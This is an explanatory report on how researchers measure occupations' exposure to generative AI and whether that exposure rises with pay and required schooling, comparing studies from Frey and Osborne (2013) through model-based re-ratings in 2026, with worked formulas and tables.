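# Do Education Requirements and Wages Predict an Occupation's Exposure to Generative AI?

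## What exposure means and how it is compared with pay and schooling

Generative AI is software, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Microsoft Copilot, that produces text, computer code, images or other material on request. In recent years, economists and computer scientists have scored hundreds of occupations by how much of their work this software could do or already helps with. They call this score the occupation's exposure to AI. Many of them then check whether occupations that pay more or require more schooling are also more exposed.

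Whether exposure rises with pay and schooling depends on how researchers measure it. Those who predict exposure from descriptions of work mostly find that it rises with both, while those who study actual use find a weaker link. Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Working with AI*, scored occupations from about 200,000 conversations with Microsoft's Copilot chatbot and found a correlation of only 0.13 between score and wage, where 0 means no straight-line relationship and 1 a perfect one. Other records show use peaking among occupations that pay somewhat above the median.

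### From tasks to an occupation's score

Most of these studies start from O\*NET, a database sponsored by the US Department of Labor that describes what each occupation does and requires. Version 30.2 covers 923 occupations and 18,796 occupation-task pairs (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026, *Who Counts as Exposed?*). A task is a duty specific to a job. For economists, the database's public site, O\*NET OnLine, lists sixteen tasks, including compiling and analyzing data to forecast market trends, explaining the economic impact of policies to the public, teaching economics, and testifying at regulatory or legislative hearings.

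Tasks are hard to compare across jobs, so O\*NET also links them to work activities, which are more general duties that many occupations share. Tomlinson and colleagues count about 2,000 detailed activities, which O\*NET groups into 332 intermediate activities and then into 41 generalized ones. An economist's appearance before a legislature fits the detailed activity "Testify at legal or legislative proceedings", which could also apply to a police officer or an engineer. At the generalized level, economists' work includes "Getting Information" and "Analyzing Data or Information". A researcher who scores tasks can score an economist's data analysis differently from a biologist's, while one who scores activities gives both the same score.

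To build a predicted score, a rater first marks each task. Mouchel and colleagues follow a rule from *GPTs are GPTs*, an influential study by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues. A task gets 1 if a general-purpose AI system could at least halve the time it takes with no loss of quality, and 0 if no such saving is possible. It gets one half if the saving would depend on extra software or on the ability to interpret images. The occupation's score is the average of these marks, weighted by the share of working time that goes to each task:

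score = (time share of task 1 × mark of task 1) + (time share of task 2 × mark of task 2) + …

Suppose a hypothetical economist spends 40% of the week analyzing data (rated 1), 30% writing research reports (rated 0.5), 20% teaching (rated 0.5) and 10% testifying (rated 0). The economist's exposure score is 0.40 + 0.15 + 0.10, or 0.65. Counting the four tasks equally would give 0.50. Mouchel and colleagues describe their measure as an index of how widely AI applies to a job's working time. Neither 0.65 nor 0.50 means that AI will automate that share of the job.

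Researchers lack complete records of how workers spend their hours, so they infer the weights from O\*NET surveys, in which workers report how often they do each task and how important it is. Mouchel and colleagues turn the frequency answers into shares of working time. Tomlinson and colleagues use importance instead. They raise 2 to the power of a task's importance rating on a five-point scale, then multiply by the share of workers who call the task relevant to their job. A task rated 5 therefore counts four times as much as an equally relevant task rated 3.

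The two methods can give tasks quite different weights. In the 2022 ratings reproduced in the Voorhees Center's *Economists*, economists do research daily and teach more than weekly, and research scores 85 out of 100 for importance while teaching scores 80. Weights based on frequency would give research about two and a half times the weight of teaching. Tomlinson and colleagues' importance formula would give it only about 15% more, leaving relevance aside.

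### Four meanings of exposure

One meaning of exposure is how much of an occupation's work AI could speed up or do. This report uses "predicted exposure" for ratings of this that people or a language model make without looking at use. Such ratings can identify an exposed occupation before anyone in it has adopted AI, but they can also exceed actual use. Mouchel and colleagues give the example of general pediatricians, to whom Eloundou and colleagues assign an exposure of 48%. The ratings also become outdated as AI improves. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) notes in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* (August 2026) that the predictions it draws on assume AI no more capable than what existed in mid-2023.

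Exposure can also mean what people use AI for on one company's platform, and two such measures recur in the literature. Microsoft researchers' AI applicability score draws on how often, how successfully and how broadly people use Copilot for an occupation's work activities. Anthropic's observed exposure counts tasks that raters consider feasible for AI and that also show enough work use of Claude, the company's chatbot. It gives extra weight to tasks that people hand over to Claude largely whole.

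Both measures are based on real behavior, but as BLS notes, neither directly observes whether workers in a given occupation used AI on the job. Instead, a classifier matches each conversation to a task or activity, which then counts toward the scores of occupations that involve that kind of work. A student who asks Copilot about a regression may therefore add to the score for economists.

Platforms also attract some occupations far more than others. In *Who Uses AI?*, Yin and Ogut (2026) compared the mix of occupations in conversation logs with the mix in the US workforce. Computer and mathematical occupations make up 3.4% of employment but accounted for 32% of consumer conversations with Claude and 52% of business use. Food preparation workers hold 8.8% of jobs but generated 0.7% of conversations. A low score can also mean that workers use other tools. Lawyers, for instance, may rely on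 specialized legal services, which don't appear in a general chatbot's logs.

Researchers can instead ask workers directly. The adoption rate is the share of workers in an occupation, or of those doing a task, who say they use generative AI for it. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) measured it with a national online survey of Americans aged 18 to 64. Respondents named an occupation and then saw its ten most important detailed work activities. The survey asked which of these they did at work and which they regularly used generative AI for.

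Surveys count people who do not use AI, whom chat logs miss, but their samples are small for comparing occupations. The four survey waves together reached 13,920 employed people, an average of about seventeen for each of the roughly 830 occupations in US wage statistics. Adoption also differs from predicted exposure. Bick and colleagues found that predicted exposure accounted for between 5% and 53% of the differences in adoption between occupations, depending on which score they used.

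The measures above do not forecast what will happen to jobs, although people often use "exposure" in that sense in public debate. BLS combines three predicted measures and the two usage measures into four categories, from low to very high, and warns readers against treating a category as a forecast of employment, wages or worker replacement. Tomlinson and colleagues give the example of the cash machine, which took over a core task of bank tellers. Banks then opened more branches because each one cost less to run, and the number of teller jobs rose.

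Current projections also show only a loose link between exposure and employment growth. Data scientists and customer service representatives both score high on Copilot applicability, at 0.36 and 0.41, compared with an average of 0.07 for construction workers. Yet BLS projects that employment of data scientists will grow by 35%, partly because of demand for AI systems, while it expects computers to take over more of customer service representatives' interactions, as TechInformed reported.

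### Where the pay and schooling figures come from

Wages in these studies usually come from the Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics (OEWS), a BLS survey of employers. The latest round samples about 1.1 million workplaces and covers some 830 occupations (BLS, *Technical Notes for May 2025 OEWS Estimates*). The average annual wage across these occupations was $69,770 (BLS, *Occupational Employment and Wages*, 2026). Economists had a median wage of $115,440 in 2024.

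The survey counts tips, commissions and production bonuses as wages, but not overtime pay or other bonuses. It also leaves out the self-employed and partners in unincorporated firms, so the figure for lawyers omits many law-firm partners and the figure for writers omits freelancers. These omissions probably matter most near the top of the pay scale, where the studies of AI use disagree with the predictions.

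Researchers also have to match the wage data to O\*NET, which divides some occupations more finely. For example, O\*NET lists tour guides and travel guides separately, but they share one wage entry, so Tomlinson and colleagues pooled the two occupations' tasks. After dropping occupations with missing data, they had 785 left, with 149.8 million workers.

The Current Population Survey, a household survey that the Census Bureau conducts for BLS, is a second source on pay and the usual source on workers' own schooling. It records individuals' earnings and education, which researchers average by occupation. Bick and colleagues modeled their AI survey on it, often using the same wording, so they could check their sample against official figures.

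For the schooling that an occupation calls for, researchers return to O\*NET. Its surveys ask people who do the job, or experts on it, how much education a new hire needs. For economists the answers were a master's degree, a doctorate and a bachelor's degree. Some researchers use the most common answer. Others use the Job Zone, O\*NET's five-step scale of the preparation an occupation needs, which O\*NET OnLine's *Job Zones* defines as follows:

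| Job Zone | Preparation | Typical education | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Little or none | Sometimes a high school diploma | Dishwashers, baristas |
| 2 | Some | Usually a high school diploma | Tellers, customer service representatives |
| 3 | Medium | Vocational school, related on-the-job experience or an associate's degree | Electricians, medical assistants |
| 4 | Considerable | Usually a four-year bachelor's degree | Database administrators, graphic designers |
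| 5 | Extensive | Usually graduate school | Lawyers, pharmacists |

O\*NET places economists in Job Zone 5. *Procedures for O\*NET Job Zone Assignment* (Rivkin and Craven, 2021) describes how an occupation gets its zone. Two trained analysts, working separately, start from survey answers on required education, the main criterion, and then consider work experience and on-the-job training, which can move an occupation up. They compare the result with the occupation's previous zone and with related jobs (physical therapists are in Zone 5, their assistants in Zone 3 and their aides in Zone 2), and a senior analyst settles any disagreement.

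Job Zones therefore measure more than schooling. An electrician reaches Zone 3 through an apprenticeship of three or four years, with no degree. The zones can also lag behind the labor market because analysts classify or reclassify about 100 occupations a year. At that rate, covering all of O\*NET would take around nine years.

An occupation's education requirement can differ considerably from the schooling of the people who work in it. A household survey counts a barista with a bachelor's degree as a graduate, even though the occupation is in Zone 1. If exposure rises with the requirement, work that calls for a degree is more open to AI. A rise in AI use with workers' own schooling could be due to the work they do, or to graduates taking up new software more quickly in any job, so a study that finds one pattern has not shown the other.

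### Reading a correlation

Researchers can plot each occupation as a dot, with pay on the horizontal axis and exposure score on the vertical axis. The wage gradient is how exposure changes from low-paid to high-paid occupations. The most common summary of such a plot is the correlation, *r*, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the dots follow a straight line. An *r* of 1 means they all lie on a rising line, −1 means they all lie on a falling line, and 0 means no straight line predicts exposure better than guessing the average for every occupation.

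Squaring a correlation, *r*, gives the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line relationship with the other accounts for. Tomlinson and colleagues found a correlation of 0.13 between an occupation's Copilot score and its wage. This squares to less than 2%, so pay is almost no help in guessing the score. Their scores have a correlation of 0.73 with the predictions of Eloundou and colleagues, which squares to about 53%. Both correlations weight each occupation by its number of workers, which affects the results.

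*r* measures how closely the dots follow a straight line, not how steep the line is, so exposure could rise only slightly with pay and still give an *r* near 1. *r* also doesn't show whether the relationship is straight or curved. If five pay groups, from lowest to highest, had average scores of 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1, *r* would be exactly 0 even though pay and score are clearly related. If the averages were 1, 2, 3, 4 and 2, *r* would be about 0.55. A reader who saw only that number could assume that exposure rises steadily with pay, when the best-paid group actually scores no higher than the second-lowest.

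For this reason many studies also show a binned scatterplot. The researcher sorts occupations by wage, cuts them into equal groups and plots the average score of each group. Tomlinson and colleagues use twenty groups. Reducing several hundred dots to twenty makes a hump or a plateau easy to see. But averaging also hides how much the occupations within a group differ from one another, so the averages can rise steadily with wage even when *r* is low. The averages describe the typical occupation at each level of pay, and *r* gives a sense of how far a single occupation may be from it.

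## How predictions of exposure by pay and schooling changed between 2013 and 2023

In 2013, a widely cited forecast of automation in the United States put low-paid workers at the greatest risk. A 2019 study of patents instead found AI exposure highest in well-paid work, and a 2023 study of the systems behind ChatGPT also found that exposure generally rose with pay. Over that decade, researchers changed the question they asked, and the technology they studied shifted from robots and pattern-recognition software to systems that write.

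### Frey and Osborne's forecast

In *The Future of Employment*, Frey and Osborne (2013) asked which US jobs computers could take over completely. They focused on machine learning, which is software that learns patterns from data, and mobile robots, such as self-driving vehicles.

Frey and Osborne worked with a group of machine-learning researchers to label 70 occupations from their O\*NET descriptions, choosing only those they felt most confident about. They marked an occupation 1 if the best equipment of the day could do every one of its tasks, given enough data, and 0 if not. To cover the rest, they picked nine O\*NET ratings of job requirements they expected to be hard to automate, covering dexterity and cramped workplaces, originality and the fine arts, and social skills such as negotiation, persuasion and caring for others. They then trained a statistical model on the ratings and labels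 of the 70 occupations and used it to estimate a probability of computerization for each of 702 occupations.

Frey and Osborne classed occupations with a probability of computerisation above 0.7 as high-risk, and these held 47% of US employment. Another 19% of employment was at medium risk, and 33% was at low risk, with a probability below 0.3. They plotted the probability against an occupation's median wage and against the share of its workers with a bachelor's degree, and found a strong negative relationship in both cases. They gave no coefficients, so it is hard to compare the strength of these relationships with later findings.

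The choice of obstacles helps explain the slope. Low-risk occupations averaged 51 for originality and 48 for persuasion, while high-risk occupations averaged 32 for each. Manual dexterity averaged 22 in low-risk occupations and 36 in high-risk ones. In the model, then, mostly creative and social demands lowered a job's risk, and jobs with those demands tend to pay more. For example, the model rated lawyers as low-risk and paralegals as high-risk.

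Frey and Osborne tested the model by training it on half of the labeled occupations and using it to classify the other half. It scored about 0.89 on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The model could therefore reproduce the researchers' judgments about machines from the nine ratings, but the test did not measure whether those judgments were right.

Enough time has passed for a partial check of the forecast, which Frey and Osborne (2017) later published in a journal. They expected the high-risk jobs to become automatable "perhaps over the next decade or two" and did not estimate how many would actually disappear. Broady, Dunson and Barr (2026), in *Rethinking Automation Risk*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, compared the probabilities with what happened to employment and wages between 2019 and 2024:

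| Frey and Osborne's risk group | Occupations | Occupations that lost jobs | Average change in employment | Average change in wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 36 | 21 | −3% | +26% |
| Moderate | 18 | 11 | −6% | +21% |
| Low | 16 | 8 | +8% | +22% |

The low-risk group did best on employment, as the forecast implied. But the high-risk group did no worse than the moderate-risk group, and its wages grew fastest. These averages weight every occupation equally, so even a very small occupation can shift them. Employment of fashion models, to whom Frey and Osborne had assigned a 0.98 probability of computerisation, rose by 131%. Excluding fashion models lowers the high-risk group's average wage growth to about 23% and leaves its average employment down by about 6%, the same as in the moderate-risk group. Employment of telemarketers, whose probability was 0.99, fell by 51%.

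The sample also covers only the extremes of Copilot applicability. Broady and colleagues started from the 40 occupations with the highest scores and the 40 with the lowest, and could match 70 of them to a Frey and Osborne probability. The period includes the pandemic, and they do not claim that automation caused any of the changes. On this evidence, the 2013 forecast did somewhat better than chance at separating safe jobs from the rest, but it was little help in predicting which of the remaining jobs would shrink.

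### Machine learning on its own

Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock (2018), in *What Can Machines Learn*, asked which activities within a job suited machine learning instead of whether the whole job could disappear. They left out robots and treated extensive physical activity as an obstacle to machine learning.

The researchers had raters on a crowdsourcing platform score 2,069 detailed work activities against 23 statements, using a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree." One criterion was whether people can measure an activity's inputs and results well enough for a machine to learn the link between them. The researchers then combined the scores by task and by occupation into a measure they called suitability for machine learning.

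An occupation's suitability for machine learning had almost no relationship with its pay. Its correlation with wage percentile was −0.14, so wage percentile accounted for about 2% of the variation in suitability. Its correlation with the percentile of the total wage bill (an occupation's wage multiplied by its employment) was 0.10.

The most suitable occupations included concierges, mechanical drafters, funeral directors and brokerage clerks, and the least suitable included massage therapists, animal scientists, archeologists and plasterers. Neither group is confined to one part of the pay scale. Scores also varied much less across occupations (standard deviation 0.11 points) than across tasks (0.31), because most jobs mix suitable and unsuitable activities. When occupations' scores are this close, raters' errors can easily hide a modest relationship with pay.

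The slight negative relationship between wages and exposure appeared again in later work by the same team. The Hoover Institution's *How Will Machine Learning Transform the Labor Market*, which draws on a 2019 paper by the three researchers, concludes that machine learning would disproportionately affect people in lower-wage jobs.

### One method for three technologies

The studies by Frey and Osborne and by Brynjolfsson and colleagues differ in so many ways that it is hard to attribute their different results to the technology alone. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Labor Market* (2019), Michael Webb applied a single method to robots, software and AI. He found that low-wage jobs were most exposed to robots, middle-wage jobs to software and high-wage jobs to AI. Because the method was the same, the different results must come from the technologies, or at least from what their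 patents describe.

Webb measured exposure using the text of patents. Companies pay to file patents, so a patent is some evidence that its owner sees a use for the invention. For AI, he collected 16,400 patents whose titles or abstracts contained terms such as "neural network", and an algorithm extracted about 8,000 verb-object pairs from them, such as "diagnose disease". He then extracted the same kind of pairs from O\*NET's task descriptions. For example, a doctor's task of interpreting tests to diagnose a patient's condition gives "interpret, test" and "diagnose, condition". A job scores higher the more often its pairs appear in AI patents, with extra weight for tasks that are frequent, important and relevant to the job.

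Muro, Whiton and Maxim (2019), in *What Jobs Are Affected by AI*, a Brookings Institution report, combined Webb's scores with data on pay and schooling. They expressed exposure in standard deviations from the average job. A smoothed curve of exposure against wages rose to a peak at the 90th percentile and then declined, which they took to mean that the very best-paid workers, such as chief executives, were somewhat protected. Schooling gave a similar shape:

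| Workers' own schooling | Average exposure |
|---|---|
| Less than high school | 0.00 |
| High school | 0.04 |
| Some college | 0.03 |
| Bachelor's degree | 0.21 |
| Graduate or professional degree | 0.15 |

These differences are small compared with those between occupations. Market research analysts, who earned $70,620 on average in 2017, scored 3.03, while restaurant cooks, who earned $25,430, scored −1.37. Scores also differed widely between some related jobs, such as computer programmers (1.96) and web developers (−0.07).

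The AI in these patents was not generative AI. Common phrases concerned diagnosing and predicting, but also controlling engines, robots and turbines. As a result, farming, fishing and forestry had the highest average exposure of any occupational group, at 1.48, while factory production work scored 0.84 and office and administrative support scored −0.34. Exposure rose with pay overall, but Muro and colleagues' scores implied that AI would change farm work more than clerical work.

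### Rating tasks against a language model

ChatGPT came out in November 2022. In *GPTs are GPTs*, Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023) scored US occupations for exposure to large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT, which learn from large amounts of text. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. The fourth, Daniel Rock, had helped create the machine-learning suitability score, and the new method built on that approach. *Science* published a version of the paper in 2024.

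A rater imagines a worker of average skill who has a laptop and access to the model, and applies the halving test that Mouchel and colleagues later borrowed. The work must also be good enough that the person who receives it wouldn't notice or care that a model had helped. The researchers acknowledge that the 50% threshold is somewhat arbitrary. They chose it because raters could easily apply it and because they expected real savings to fall short of the estimates.

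The rater gives each task one of four labels. The table applies them to ten tasks from a hypothetical museum educator's job:

| Label | Test | Tasks in the hypothetical job |
|---|---|---|
| E0, no exposure | The model would not halve the time at equal quality, or the task needs a lot of human interaction | Leading tours; demonstrating crafts; setting up displays; supervising school groups |
| E1, direct exposure | The model alone would halve the time | Drafting letters to schools; editing leaflets |
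| E2, exposure through software | The model alone would not halve the time, but software built on top of it could | Summarizing long reports; searching the museum's records; finding current visitor rules online |
| E3, exposure through images | The model would halve the time if it came with a system that reads and creates images | Editing pictures for posters |

For their analysis, Eloundou and colleagues fold E3 into E2. They then calculate three scores from the share of tasks under each label:

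α (alpha) = E1

β (beta) = E1 + 0.5 × E2

ζ (zeta) = E1 + E2

Of the museum educator's ten tasks, two are E1 and four are E2. That gives an alpha of 0.2, a beta of 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4 and a zeta of 0.6. Alpha is meant as a lower bound and zeta as an upper bound. The researchers prefer beta, and Mouchel and colleagues follow that version.

O\*NET also separates an occupation's core tasks from its supplemental ones, and Eloundou and colleagues give core tasks double weight in much of their analysis. Suppose that six of the museum educator's tasks are core: both E1 tasks, three of the four E2 tasks and the tours. The weights add up to 16, of which E1 has 4 and E2 has 7. With the same labels, alpha rises to 0.25, beta to about 0.47 and zeta to about 0.69.

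Human raters and an early version of GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time, applied the rubric. The human raters were the researchers themselves and contractors who had already reviewed model outputs for OpenAI. They labeled detailed work activities and a subset of tasks, while GPT-4 rated every pair of task and occupation using slightly different instructions. Averaged over occupations, the human ratings were 0.14 for alpha, 0.30 for beta and 0.46 for zeta, and the GPT-4 ratings were 0.14, 0.34 and 0.55. Measured by beta, about 80% of workers were in occupations with at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19% were in occupations with more than half exposed.

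Humans and GPT-4 agreed on alpha for 80.8% of tasks, but this overstates how closely their ratings match. Both put only about 15% of tasks in E1, so two raters assigning labels at random in those proportions would agree about 75% of the time. The correlation between their alpha ratings was just 0.22, compared with 0.59 for beta and 0.65 for zeta. The low agreement on alpha matters because it is the only one of the three measures that doesn't depend on software that has yet to be built.

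### Exposure by pay, schooling and training

Using beta, Eloundou and colleagues found that higher-paid occupations tended to be more exposed, whether people or GPT-4 did the rating. People rated well-paid occupations as slightly less exposed than GPT-4 did. Many low-paid occupations still had high exposure, and many well-paid ones had little.

Exposure rose over the first four Job Zones and then leveled off or fell:

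| Job Zone | Alpha (human) | Beta (human) | Zeta (human) | Beta (GPT-4) | Workers in occupations with beta above 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0% |
| 2 | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 6.1% |
| 3 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 10.6% |
| 4 | 0.23 | 0.47 | 0.71 | 0.51 | 34.5% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.45 | 26.5% |

Exposure rises most from Zone 3 to Zone 4, where occupations begin to call for a bachelor's degree. Median income rises across all five zones, from about $30,000 to just over $80,000, but exposure falls in Zone 5, so the jobs with the longest preparation and highest pay are not the most exposed.

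Because Job Zones mix schooling with experience and training, Eloundou and colleagues also used the Bureau of Labor Statistics' classification of the education a new worker typically needs. Human-rated beta was 0.10 for occupations requiring no credential, 0.20 for a high school diploma, 0.47 for a bachelor's degree, 0.46 for a master's and 0.41 for a doctorate or professional degree. The main exception was a small group of occupations, with 2.9 million workers, that typically require some college but no degree. Their median income was $40,970, below that of occupations requiring only a high school diploma, yet their human-rated beta was 0.39. Their beta based on GPT-4's ratings was 0.53, the highest of any education group.

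Exposure varied even less regularly with on-the-job training. Occupations that require none had a median income of $77,440 and a beta of 0.42, while those with short-term training had a median income of $33,370 and a beta of 0.21. Occupations that people enter through an apprenticeship, such as those in the skilled trades, had a median income of $55,995 and a beta of 0.04, so they paid much more than occupations with short-term training but had almost no exposure to language models.

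Eloundou and colleagues also related exposure to how important O\*NET rates various skills for each occupation. Programming and writing were associated with higher exposure, while science and critical thinking were associated with lower exposure. Many jobs that require a doctorate or a medical degree depend heavily on science, which could explain why average exposure drops at the top.

These results depend on raters who mostly had no experience of the jobs. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that their annotators came from a narrow range of occupations and, when labeling a work activity, mostly didn't know which jobs it belonged to. For example, the activity "Execute sales or other financial transactions" includes both cashing checks in a casino, which happens face to face, and emailing customers about an online order, which happens entirely on a computer. GPT-4's labels also changed with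 the wording of its instructions, and both GPT-4 and the human annotators had trouble with tasks such as negotiation, where several people would have to change their habits before a model could help.

The rubric also describes a model that could handle at most 2,000 words of context and knew nothing about the past year. Current systems read far longer documents and search the web, so many E2 tasks would now count as E1, and the 2023 alpha understates what a chatbot can do alone. Newer ratings under the same rubric may not show the same wage gradient as the original ratings.

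### Why the sign changed

Several occupations swapped places between 2013 and 2023. The table sets Frey and Osborne's probability of full computerization beside the human-rated beta of Eloundou and colleagues, with each task counted equally:

| Occupation | Probability of computerization (2013) | Language-model exposure, beta (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Cement masons and concrete finishers | 94% | 0% |
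| Pile driver operators | 82% | 0% |
| Dishwashers | 77% | 0% |
| Interpreters and translators | 38% | 82% |
| Public relations specialists | 18% | 81% |
| Writers and authors | 4% | 83% |

A robot could in principle wash dishes or finish concrete, but a language model can't. In 2013, Frey and Osborne expected originality to protect writers from automation, but ten years later Eloundou and colleagues found that writing was among the skills most closely tied to exposure. Part of this reversal comes from a difference in what they measured. Frey and Osborne estimated the chance that machines could do a whole job, while Eloundou and colleagues estimated how much of it a model could speed up. A writer who saves time on most tasks would be highly exposed by the second measure, even if still needed for all of them.

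The 2018 machine-learning score is a closer comparison because it also came from raters applying a list of criteria to O\*NET activities. Animal scientists were among the five occupations with the lowest suitability scores, but they were among the five most exposed in the 2023 human alpha ratings, at 67%. Eloundou and colleagues note that their wage result conflicts with earlier evaluations of machine learning. The method changed much less than the technology between the two sets of scores, which supports the technology as the main explanation.

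A regression of the 2023 scores on those from earlier studies estimates how exposure varies with each earlier measure while holding the others fixed. Webb's robot score had a clear negative relationship with language-model exposure. Occupations ten percentiles higher on it scored about 0.04 lower. Webb's software and AI scores both had positive relationships with exposure, but the one for AI was weak, with a ten-percentile increase corresponding to a difference of less than 0.01. Webb's patent-based AI score and the 2023 scores were both generally higher for better-paid work, but they were not closely matched across jobs. The earlier measures and pay together accounted for roughly 60% to 70% of the variation in the 2023 scores.

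The regression included an index that Felten, Raj and Seamans developed in papers from 2018 onward and applied to language models in 2023. It links AI's progress in particular capabilities to the human abilities that O\*NET lists for each occupation. An occupation scores high if it relies on abilities in which AI has advanced. The index doesn't rate individual tasks, which may be why it was mostly unrelated to the scores of Eloundou and colleagues once the regression held the other measures fixed.

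In the same regression, using the main GPT-4 ratings, the Felten index had a coefficient of 0.010, which was not statistically significant, when pay was included, and a significant coefficient of 0.025 when pay was left out. A coefficient grows in this way when occupations with a high index also tend to pay more, so the index probably rises with wages among jobs that are alike on the other measures.

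Pew Research Center's *Which U.S. Workers Are More Exposed to AI on Their Jobs*, also from 2023, first grouped jobs by exposure and then compared what workers in each group earned in 2022. Average pay was $33 an hour in the most exposed jobs, $30 in the middle group and $20 in the least exposed. Most of the difference was therefore between the least exposed jobs and the other two groups.

Schooling did not fully account for the pay gap between more and less exposed jobs. College graduates earned $41 an hour in the most exposed jobs and $26 in the least exposed. The pay difference between the most exposed jobs and the middle group varied by sex. Men earned $39 an hour in the most exposed jobs, compared with $31 in the middle group, while women earned $28, compared with $29.

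## How the rating rule changes the predicted wage gradient

The 2023 exposure ratings by Eloundou and colleagues rose with pay, and with schooling up to the bachelor's degree. One language model and a small group of people produced the ratings, which covered only American jobs and the AI of early 2023. Several teams have since repeated the exercise with newer models, different questions and British workers, and well-paid and highly skilled work still scores higher on average. The size of the gap depends on the rule that turns a judgment about a task into a number. The same rule affects the rank of clerical work, which many people do without a degree.

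### Seven newer models rate the same tasks

Mouchel and colleagues had seven open-weight models rate all 18,796 O\*NET pairs of occupation and task. They kept the 2023 question, whether AI could halve the time a task takes at equal quality, but asked it about a newer system, an agent that browses the web, fills in forms and works in Microsoft 365 or Google Workspace with the employee's own login. The agent has no custom connection to a company's databases.

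Each model rated every task twice. In the run without context, it saw only the task, the occupation and the related work activities. In the run with context, it also received up to five passages from news articles and research abstracts, along with six O\*NET facts about working conditions, such as how often the job involves face-to-face discussion. It then had to split the task into steps and label the whole task by the step that takes the most time. Under that rule, presenting a case to a jury counts as unexposed even if AI could write the lawyer's notes. The run with context added the passages, the facts and the rule all at once, so comparing the two runs cannot show which addition mattered most.

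The researchers combined the seven models' ratings using either a plain average or a weighted average, with weights chosen to bring the scores as close as possible to records of which tasks people use Claude for. They call this weighting calibration. Combining the ratings with and without context, and with and without calibration, gives four versions to compare with the GPT-4 ratings from 2023.

### Credit for software that does not exist yet

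Every version needs a rule for tasks that a chatbot could not speed up enough alone, but that further software or image tools could. Eloundou and colleagues gave this middle category no credit in alpha, half credit in beta and full credit in zeta. Mouchel and colleagues call the credit δ (delta) and vary it from 0 to 1:

score = (time share of directly exposed tasks) + δ × (time share of tasks that need more software or image tools)

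The hypothetical museum educator has ten tasks, of which two are directly exposed and four are in the middle category. If each task takes equal time, the occupation scores 0.2 + 0.4δ. A policymaker who calls occupations exposed when they score above 0.5 would classify museum educators as exposed only if δ is greater than 0.75.

The choice has large effects on national totals. Mouchel and colleagues counted the American workers whose occupations score above 0.5, in millions:

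| δ | 2023 GPT-4 ratings | Newer models, context | Newer models, context and calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 | 13.9 | 8.6 |
| 0.25 | 10.5 | 23.9 | 16.8 |
| 0.5 | 36.2 | 39.0 | 30.1 |
| 0.75 | 61.5 | 46.0 | 38.0 |
| 1 | 74.1 | 48.7 | 45.0 |

The newer models' ratings produce more exposed workers than GPT-4's when δ is 0, and far fewer when δ is 1. Most of the difference is in the middle category, where exposure depends on software that has not been built yet. GPT-4 put 41% of tasks in that category, while the newer models, given context, put only 12% to 24% there. Six of the seven newer models also rated more tasks as directly exposed than GPT-4 did.

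Mouchel and colleagues argue that no data can settle the value of δ, because it depends on a judgment about how much unrealized potential should count today. Someone planning retraining for the next decade has reason to set it high, while someone describing what a worker could do now has reason to set it near 0. The researchers keep 0.5 so that readers can compare their scores with beta.

The paper gives no wage results for other values of δ, the credit given for future software, but the 2023 human ratings allow a rough check on schooling. Job Zone 4 scores about eight times as high as Job Zone 1 on alpha, beta and zeta alike, while the difference between the two zones grows from 0.20 to 0.62 as δ rises from 0 to 1. Zones 4 and 5 tie at a δ of 0, and Zone 5 falls 0.08 below Zone 4 at a δ of 1.

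### Exposure by wage fifth

Mouchel and colleagues sorted workers into five groups of roughly equal size by their occupation's median wage in 2021, then averaged the exposure scores in each group, with δ at 0.5:

| Median wage of occupation | 2023 GPT-4 ratings | No context | No context, calibrated | Context | Context, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $24,000–30,000 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
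| $30,000–38,000 | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| $38,000–49,000 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| $49,000–77,000 | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| $77,000–202,000 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| Top fifth divided by bottom fifth | 2.8 | 2.9 | 4.7 | 3.9 | 4.9 |
| Top fifth minus bottom fifth | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.33 |

Exposure rises with wages from the bottom fifth of workers to the top in every version, except that the second fifth scores higher than the third in the two versions without context.

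Whether the gradient became steeper depends on whether steepness is measured as a ratio or a difference. Calibrating the no-context version raises the ratio between the top and bottom fifths from 2.9 to 4.7, but the difference between them barely changes, from 0.48 to 0.50. The calibrated version with context has the highest ratio, 4.9, and almost the same difference as the 2023 ratings. A claim that AI exposure is "concentrating" among the well paid could be based on either measure.

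When exposure is measured as the share of workers in occupations that score above 0.5, the rating rule changes the order of the top two wage fifths. In the 2023 ratings, the share was 41% in the fourth fifth and 34% in the top fifth. With context and calibration, it is 31% in the fourth fifth and 38% in the top fifth. In the bottom fifth, the share falls from 4.7% to 0.5%, so a retraining program that used this cut-off with the second set of ratings would reach almost nobody there.

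Context alone, without calibration, halves the average score of the lowest-paid fifth and cuts that of the highest-paid fifth by a third. Part of this comes from labeling a task by its slowest step, which lowers the score of work that people do in person. The news articles also contribute, because they come mostly from business and technology outlets, which report on AI in offices much more than on AI in kitchens or warehouses. Mouchel and colleagues warn that a low score in such jobs reflects a lack of documented uses, not evidence that AI cannot help.

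Scores for single occupations can shift much more than those for the wage groups. With context and calibration, market research analysts rise from 0.50 to 0.89 and paralegals from 0.53 to 0.86. Court reporters drop from 0.96 to 0.21, and general pediatricians fall to 0.05, about a tenth of their 2023 score.

### Why fitting scores to Claude use steepens the gradient

Calibration starts from the task-level values behind Anthropic's observed exposure. Only 7.6% of the tasks that Mouchel and colleagues could match have a value above zero. The average across all tasks is 0.067, while the seven models' average ratings range from 0.205 to 0.369 in the run with context.

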